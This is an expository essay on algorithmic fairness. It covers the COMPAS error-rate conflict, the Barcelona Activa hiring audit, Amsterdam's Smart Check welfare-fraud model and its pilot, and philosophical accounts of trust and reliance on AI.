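Suppose a model gives the correct probability *q* that a person will commit a crime. Let *M* be the harm of missing someone who will, and *F* the harm of flagging someone who will not. Flagging a person does less expected harm than leaving her alone if

q × M > (1 − q) × F

which means that *q* must be greater than F / (F + M). The threshold therefore depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. An employer that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to a true probability has implicitly decided that rejecting a good applicant is exactly as bad as accepting a poor one.

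*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. A ratio of 2.6 implies flagging people whose estimated chance of reoffending is above 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to about 6%. At the lower threshold, a court could treat a defendant as dangerous even though she had a 94% chance of not reoffending. Better data would make the estimate of her risk more accurate, but it would not show whether the crimes prevented justify jailing her for a month. Defendants and victims may well disagree about that.

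Sometimes capacity sets the threshold, as when a hospital has places for only 3% of its patients. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show mathematically that a more accurate ranking can then increase the difference between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and need is normally distributed in both, but the average in group A is half a standard deviation higher. In their model, the results would be roughly these:

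| Share of people who get help | Quality of the ranking | How much likelier a member of A is to get help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Perfect | 1.4 times |
| 4.5% | Perfect | 3 times |
| 4.5% | Poor (correlation with need of 0.2) | 1.2 times |

A poor ranking is partly random, and this randomness gives group B more of the places. Moon and colleagues point out that removing bias from the data does not prevent this if a real difference between the groups remains.

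But a large difference in selection isn't necessarily unfair. If members of group A really are sicker, most people would want them to get more of the places, and the poor ranking wastes places on people who need them less. The result is more troubling when the ranking measures something other than need, such as cost, or when being selected is a burden. A hospital could also create more places, which changing the model can't do.

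### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used data from Broward County, Florida, to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statements were true, which Chouldechova showed can happen when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending.

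Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* will reoffend. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. The precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. These quantities are related as follows:

1. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.
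2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. There are (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, but *p* differs, their false positive rates must differ too. For example:

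| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. A developer could adjust the tool to avoid this, but only by giving up equal precision. If the tool missed 40% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, a flag would be right 75% of the time in group A and only 43% of the time in group B.

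In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of White defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

Another measure, *demographic parity*, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises work showing that, when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates and with *calibration*. Calibration means that a given score implies the same risk in every group.

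### What the conflict proves

The formula implies that no imperfect tool can have equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false positive rates for groups with different base rates. This is true however the tool works, so replacing COMPAS with judges who sort defendants into "dangerous" and "safe" would not avoid the conflict.

It doesn't prove that COMPAS was fair, or that the base rates were correct, since recorded offences also depend on whom the police watch. Nor does the formula show that the differences between groups must be large. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied scores that are correct on average for the whole population, and found that

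total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group membership

Here "total unfairness" is a weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in the scores of people with the same outcome. The last term is the share of one group among people who reoffend, minus its share among people who do not. Total unfairness is proportional to the error, so a developer who halves the error also halves total unfairness, while an adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in this sum, so individual gaps can be large even when the total is small.

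This is compatible with Moon and colleagues' finding that accuracy can increase inequality. They compared how often groups are selected, whereas Elzayn and Goldin asked whether people with the same outcome, or the same score, fare equally. A more accurate model can widen the first gap while narrowing the second. In both cases, accuracy means how well the model predicts the label, so better predictions of cost would not have helped the Black patients whose illnesses cost less to treat.

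The conflict between fairness criteria can also weaken when people respond to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to offend partly based on how the rule will treat them. If the evidence about offenders and non-offenders looks the same in every group, the rule that minimises crime also equalises the error rates. But it does not equalise precision, and many outcomes, such as falling ill, are not choices people make in response to a rule.

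Somebody has to choose a fairness measure, and the best choice depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. These are sensible defaults, though a patient who dreads a biopsy might also care about false positives. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise assessed credit decisions, and only six applied the same measure to every feature they considered. One participant chose a different measure for each of four features, including gender and credit history.

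Law and missing data can also influence the choice of fairness measure. Holstege and colleagues used demographic parity to audit DUO because European law on indirect discrimination concerns a rule's effect on different groups. They also could not have calculated error rates for everyone, because there were only 3,179 students for whom they knew whether the grant was justified. But demographic parity cannot show whether a difference in risk scores reflects a difference in cheating. Amsterdam also had to choose a definition of fairness before it could try to make its welfare model fair.

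### Can a model be fairer than people?

Developers make all these choices, but people who decide without a model also have to weigh errors and choose what to look for, and they may do it worse. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can reduce discrimination and make it easier to prove.

They argue that discrimination by a person is hard to prove because it is hard to find out why someone made a decision. A manager accused of rejecting women may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with his decision, because people often do not know what influenced them. An investigator cannot ask him to repeat the decision a thousand times with one detail changed, but she can do this with a model. She can also examine what the model was trained to predict and which data it used, and so work out how much of a difference between groups comes from the label, the features or a real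 difference in the outcome. She can do all of this without understanding the model's code.

The health-cost study, which Sendhil Mullainathan also co-wrote, is a good example. Because the researchers had the software's inputs, predictions and label, they could trace the bias to one decision and test alternatives. They could not have found the cause so precisely if hundreds of doctors had each chosen patients by instinct. The bias was also easier to correct than the habits of hundreds of doctors would be, because the company could change one label for all its customers.

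Kleinberg and colleagues' second argument is that a model has no desire to discriminate or ulterior motive, while people's biases influence their decisions most when they have no fixed procedure to follow. Accurate predictions also help disadvantaged groups directly. An analysis of pretrial jailing decisions in New York estimated that an algorithm could in principle reduce the number of defendants jailed by 42% without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people would have benefited most because they made up nine tenths of the jail's inmates. The estimate came from past cases, and real judges might not follow the algorithm's advice.

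Other evidence also suggests that human decisions are a poor standard for judging fairness. DUO's inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often, even when those students had low risk scores. Employers favoured White names in experiments where most newer language models did not. If an organisation rejects a biased model without checking whether the staff who would replace it are more biased, it may end up with more discrimination.

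But Kleinberg and colleagues state that the argument depends on certain conditions. The developer must have chosen a suitable label and suitable data. Organisations must keep the training data and the other parts of the algorithm, and must let investigators examine and experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, for example, the parliamentary inquiry never received the model.

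The DUO case shows that even a very simple algorithm can escape scrutiny. Anyone with its scoring table could have calculated any student's score, yet the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years. DUO also held no data on students' ethnic background, which European privacy law restricts, so it needed figures from the national statistics office to measure the effect. Holstege and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows organisations to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they consider it unclear how this exception fits with privacy law. Agencies can easily use uncertainty about whether they may record ethnicity as an excuse not to check for bias.

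## How people and models together produce unequal outcomes: Barcelona and Amsterdam

An auditor who examined only DUO's scoring rule would have missed the unequal choices that its inspectors made. Barcelona and Amsterdam have each let outsiders examine a system that uses both staff and software, and the results show more precisely what an audit of the model alone can find. Barcelona's system selects candidates for jobs, and Amsterdam's selected welfare applications for investigation.

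### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers among the job seekers who have registered with it. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a recruitment platform that belongs to an outside vendor. Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas examined the whole process in *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026. It has seven stages:

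1. An employer sends in a vacancy with its requirements, hours and salary.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reads these profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer receives the shortlist, holds interviews and decides whom to hire.

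The records cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so someone the agency considered for ten jobs appears ten times.

Galdón-Clavell compared groups with the *disparate impact ratio*:

DIR = selection rate of the protected group / selection rate of the reference group

The reference group is the one with the highest selection rate. A ratio of 1 means both groups are selected at the same rate, and a ratio below 0.80 counts as adverse impact under the US guideline that Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics games. Neither European nor Spanish law sets such a threshold, so in Barcelona 0.80 is only a rule of thumb.

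### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. These shares imply a ratio of about 0.93, comfortably above 0.80. The shortlists look different once they are broken down by the kind of job:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
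| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men where the pay was low or the hours were short, and worse elsewhere. The overall hiring figure does not show this because it counts every hire equally, whatever the job pays. Analysts also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than those for men. Women were ahead of or level with men in only five of the 20 sectors, so their concentration in badly paid sectors cannot fully explain these differences.

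The hiring figure is also probably incomplete, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically find out what employers do with its shortlists. Nobody knows whether women make up the same share of any unrecorded hires as they do of the recorded ones.

The shortlisting gaps are too large to be explained by chance, although the statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat entries as independent when many concern the same people. Women were clearly less likely to reach the shortlist for both mid-salary and high-salary jobs, so it matters little that the ratio for mid-salary jobs falls just below the 0.80 line and the ratio for high-salary jobs just above it.

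The gap also shrank over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of candidates who were shortlisted fell by half for both sexes, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. An audit done only in 2017 would therefore have had very different findings from one done only in 2022.

The records contain no one aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, analysts may have searched in ways that excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Testing how TalentClue ranks profiles would not reveal their absence, because the software cannot rank people who are not in the database.

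### Was it the software or the staff?

*Applied and Filtered* cannot assign any of these gaps to a particular cause. The vendor did not disclose how TalentClue matches and ranks profiles, how much weight it gives each criterion, or the results of any fairness tests. Barcelona Activa did not have this information either, so it could not check the product it was using.

The agency's own records were also incomplete:

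- 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender, and 14.5% lacked the country of origin.
- The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience.
- Nobody recorded the search terms and filters that analysts used, or which profiles a search left out.
- Analysts did not record why they chose or rejected anyone.

The missing search records are especially worrying because TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. An analyst could have excluded every woman from a search. The audit found no evidence that anyone did this, but the available records could not have shown it.

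The figures for mid-salary jobs therefore have several possible explanations. TalentClue may have ranked women lower, and busy analysts may have taken the first suitable names. The software may have ranked women fairly, and the analysts may have passed them over. Or the women in the database may have had less of the experience these employers wanted, in which case part of the gap would reflect a real difference between candidates.

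In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those on shortlists. Analysts choose the shortlist from results that the software has ranked, and they may never read the profile of a candidate on the fifth page. The gap could therefore reflect the analysts' choices, the software's ranking, or both. To separate the two influences, the agency could save every list of results with its ranking and repeat some searches with profiles that differ only in the candidate's sex.

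An audit of TalentClue would have found the problem if it lies in the ranking, but not if it lies in the search terms or the analysts' choices. The Barcelona data don't show which is the case. Galdón-Clavell contrasts her results with a "model-output audit" that would have looked only at hiring by gender and found nothing wrong. But hires result from all seven stages, so this comparison mainly shows the danger of relying on one overall figure, which a city can do even if it studies the whole process.

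The law can encourage the narrower kind of audit. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the process around them. Researchers found that only 5% of 391 employers covered by the rule had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

### Do reviewers correct a biased list?

If TalentClue did rank women too low, the analysts could have noticed and looked further down the list. Whether people do this seems to depend on the circumstances.

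*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly the AI's recommendations favoured one race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. HR Dive reports that when the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

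As a group, these people apparently had no racial preference until they got one from the AI. A reviewer who is fair when working alone may therefore not protect against an unfair recommendation. However, the setting made correction difficult because participants had few chances to notice a pattern. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports 1,526 screening tasks in total, or about three per person. Bias was 13% lower among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences, so most of the bias remained.

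Recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters saw 100 candidates recommended by an AI model. They could look through these or skip them, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy. The study calculated how likely women were to be selected relative to men:

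| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched | 0.854 |

The recruiters decided when to skip the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. The second and third rows therefore describe different vacancies, and the AI's list may not have caused the difference between the rows. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the list, its highest-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while those they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters corrected part of the imbalance, even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from them.

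"Imbalance" is a safer word here than "bias" because Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online, not with everyone qualified for the job. A shortage of female electricians would therefore lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

The Danish recruiters could search for candidates on their own, which gave them the independent information that an effective reviewer needs. Attention may have mattered too. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted. But the experiment concerned race and used simulated decisions, while the Danish study concerned gender and used real ones, so we cannot tell from the comparison which condition made the difference. Barcelona's analysts could also run their own searches, but there is no record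 of them, so nobody can tell whether the analysts used them to correct the software or to narrow its results further.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has better evidence about its staff because the city tested both its caseworkers and its model, Smart Check, for bias. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal showed the harm a badly run search for fraud could do.

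When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told reporters for an article published by the Pulitzer Center that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. He said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

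The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection, so that investigators would see fewer applications and find errors in more of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The system worked like this:

1. The model took 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.
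2. It calculated a risk score. The developers chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each feature affected the score.
3. It flagged applications with a score above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".
4. An enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating. If so, a second employee investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision.

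The last step comes from the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, which adds that staff would receive training and instructions to prevent automation bias.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, identifies two problems with these data. The city admitted that its staff had labelled cases somewhat subjectively. Also, more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such a sample will tend to flag too many cases as suspicious.

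### What the city meant by fair

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in that group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and they wanted every group to carry an equal part of it. The results for the first version of the model show how much depended on this choice:

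| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not be flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. This is the conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova proved for COMPAS.

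The city's measure has a humane purpose, but equalising it can leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures imply that about 53 in 100 Dutch applicants and 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants had done nothing that warranted an investigation. If the city had reached its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance. If officials had shown applicants both calculations, some would surely have preferred to equalise the chance of an innocent person being flagged.

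### Opposite biases

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, and the test had no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

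The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. It is unclear why a model trained on the department's investigations would differ from them in this way. Part of the reason may be that its training data included only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, and left out the many applications they had let through.

An audit of the model alone found the first version's bias, but it could not have shown the city whether the model was better or worse than the people it was replacing. Both were unfair, and switching to the model would have moved the burden of wrongful investigation from women and Dutch nationals to men and migrants.

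### Changing the weights

The developers responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some examples count more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data were investigation-worthy, and 50 of 100 Western applicants. The developers could bring both groups to 55% with these weights:

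| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.917 = 55 | 40 cases × 1.125 = 45 |
| Western | 50 cases × 1.1 = 55 | 50 cases × 0.9 = 45 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an application needs investigating. A model trained on this data should be less likely to flag applications for a feature merely because that feature is common among non-Western applicants.

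On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved scrutiny. But Lighthouse Reports found that the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between the two groups, and that the model had become less fair to full-time parents. The developers had tried to correct only the bias related to nationality, so men were still at a disadvantage.

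Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Developers can test more specific groups, but the results become less certain as the groups get smaller.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The flags now had consequences, and the results were disappointing:

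- The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.
- It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals.
- It flagged more applications for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer.
- It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Reweighting reversed the model's two biases, so that they matched those of the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, given how many suspicious cases the training data contained. The city could easily have raised it. It is harder to explain why the biases reversed.

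Some of the difference may have been chance. The number of wrongly flagged people must have been much smaller than 1,600. If it was 240, for example, and the pilot included equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would mean about 132 women and 108 men, a gap that could well be luck. The investigators may also have influenced the result, because a flag counted as wrong only if they found nothing that justified it. If they judged migrants more harshly, they would have counted fewer of the flags on migrants as wrong, and the model would have seemed biased against the Dutch.

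The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The conclusion about bias seems fair, but the performance claim is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave the journalists. It is also hard to check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody knew whom they would have flagged in the same months. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model.

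In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### The people it would have scored

The Participation Council had told the city to stop 20 months earlier. This committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives advised Amsterdam on welfare. City employees first showed the council Smart Check in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

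Two more meetings followed. The council objected to the use of age as a sign of possible fraud, and the developers removed it along with other variables. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to end the project, because the model infringed applicants' fundamental rights and used a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also complained that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms. The council then withdrew, and the city continued without it.

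Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have approved any version of Smart Check. He thought its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He was proud of the project, which he saw as a scientific attempt to find out whether a model could be fairer than people. His frustration is understandable, since the developers had made changes at the council's request and their tests had shown that the existing process was biased too. But people whom the state can investigate at home have good reason to be emotional about how it selects them.

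Members of the elected city council also had little say. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that she and her colleagues learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, and she felt they were informed rather than consulted.

### Is consultation without a veto inclusion?

A guide by Gemeente Amsterdam, the city government, sets out the city's own scale of participation, which runs from informing residents to asking for their advice, working with them, and giving them real power to share in decisions. On that scale, the Participation Council was an adviser. It could change the contents of the model but could not decide whether the city used it.

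This consultation was limited but useful. The developers learned that applicants regarded a question about age as discriminatory, and they acted on this before anyone received a score. If the purpose of consulting affected people is to complete the list of possible losses, the city largely achieved it.

A veto would have gone further, but fifteen unelected people could then have blocked a model that turned out to be fairer than the caseworkers. The women whom caseworkers wrongly investigated had an interest in replacing the old process, even if their representatives distrusted the new one. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

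Without granting a veto, the city could still have asked the council in 2019 whether welfare applicants needed such a model at all. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought applicants' real problems were the cost of living, the amount of paperwork and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. By the autumn of 2021 officials had a nearly finished design to defend, and the council could only help improve it or oppose it.

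The city could also have agreed in advance what results would end the project, and let the council help choose them. Officials would have kept the final decision, but they could not have lowered the standard after seeing the results. When they rejected the March 2022 advice, they could have published their reasons and taken the disagreement to the elected council, which might have held its debate before the pilot instead of after.

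In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) created a successor with six to 12 members. Officials must give the new council adequate information in good time and expressly weigh any advice that arrives by the deadline, but they may still reject that advice. The city executive appoints the members, and nobody who served on the old council can join. The ordinance justifies this rule as a way to give other people a turn, but it also excludes the former members who had experience of the Smart Check dispute.

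### A failure or a safeguard that worked?

Smart Check did not do what the city built it to do. It selected more people for investigation and was not clearly fairer than the caseworkers. IJmker suggested to a colleague that half a million euros might have paid for staff to speak to applicants in person.

The pilot still worked as a test, because Amsterdam had said what it wanted to measure, measured it, and stopped when the result was unfavourable. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also gave journalists the model and ran their calculations on data that privacy law did not allow it to share. De Koning and his colleagues wanted another year or so to improve Smart Check, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink thought continuing would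 be very hard to justify.

The pilot was a weak safeguard because real applicants took part in it. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, some trial was unavoidable, but it did not have to affect anyone's benefits. The city had already had experts re-examine the first model's flags without consequences. It could have repeated this with the reweighted model on new applications, and would probably have seen at least the excess of flags before any applicant received a needless visit.

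Stopping the pilot also did nothing to help the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city could have acted on that finding without a model, by hiding applicants' names and gender from caseworkers, as Jobindex does with its recruiters, or by having a second person review a sample of the caseworkers' flags. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published their article.

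## What trust is, and how operators can trust a system to the right degree

When a model such as Smart Check flags an application, a person has to decide whether to act on the flag. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output, whatever the person believes about it. A caseworker may rely on a model because she thinks it is usually right, because her manager expects her to, or because forty other files are waiting. *Trust* is an attitude that may or may not underlie her reliance. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude is and whether anyone can have it towards a machine.

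### Vulnerability, and what justifies it

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that most psychological research on trust in AI builds on a model from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By this definition, people can trust someone they can monitor, but trust matters most when they cannot, as when a patient is under anaesthetic.

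*Trustworthiness* means the qualities that would make trust justified. Mayer and colleagues name three:

- **Ability:** the other party has the skills for the task in question.
- **Benevolence:** it wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit.
- **Integrity:** it keeps to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity are each a matter of degree, and a party can have some without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest manager who feels no attachment to her might use what she confides to benefit the company at her expense. A kind but incompetent manager might damage her career by telling the wrong people.

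They also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. Similarly, an operator may predict that a model will perform badly on handwritten forms, which gives her a reason not to rely on it there.

People can believe that someone has these qualities and be wrong. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore argues against more trust as a goal. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. She recommends trusting only the trustworthy. By this standard, if a survey shows that operators trust a tool more than before, that is an improvement only if the tool deserves it.

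### Trust and mere reliance

In the best-known account of how trust differs from reliance, Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), trusting someone means depending on their good will. Trust can therefore be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, shoppers who no longer trust one another may still buy food because they expect security guards to deter poisoners.

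However, good will may not be what defines trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* summarises the objections. People seem to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel any good will towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her.

Katherine Hawley argues instead that trust depends on commitments. Someone who counts on a colleague to bring lunch merely relies on her if the colleague never committed to it. If the two often eat together and have talked about the next day's meal, it is reasonable to feel betrayed when the colleague brings nothing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. Hawley's account suits organisations better than Baier's because a company can make a commitment even if it is unclear whether it can feel good will.

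### Can people trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On Ryan's account, people who trust someone to do something are confident that the person will do it, believe the person is competent, and are vulnerable to what the person does. They also expect the person to act out of good will or a sense of obligation, and they could feel betrayed. Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, consider it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he argues that an AI system cares about nobody and cannot take responsibility, so it can disappoint people but not betray them. He also concludes that calling AI "trustworthy" makes it seem human and diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use it.

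*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) makes a related argument about AI that generates text. Pritchard borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher who explains evolution accurately but is secretly a creationist. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out, because a trustworthy informant believes what she tells people. In his view, generative AI believes nothing, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. His argument depends on the premise that such systems don't understand language, which he acknowledges some researchers dispute. It would fail if models had something close enough to beliefs.

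Ordinary speakers do not seem to share these reservations. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ryan could still be right, because a mistake can be widespread, but designers have to deal with this attitude whether or not philosophers call it trust.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that reserving trust for people has a drawback, because it also limits our ability to distrust machines. Suppose a shopping assistant always steers customers to the product with the highest commission. It is reliable in its way, and calling it "unreliable" is too weak a criticism. Ryan could answer that customers should distrust the company that designed the assistant.

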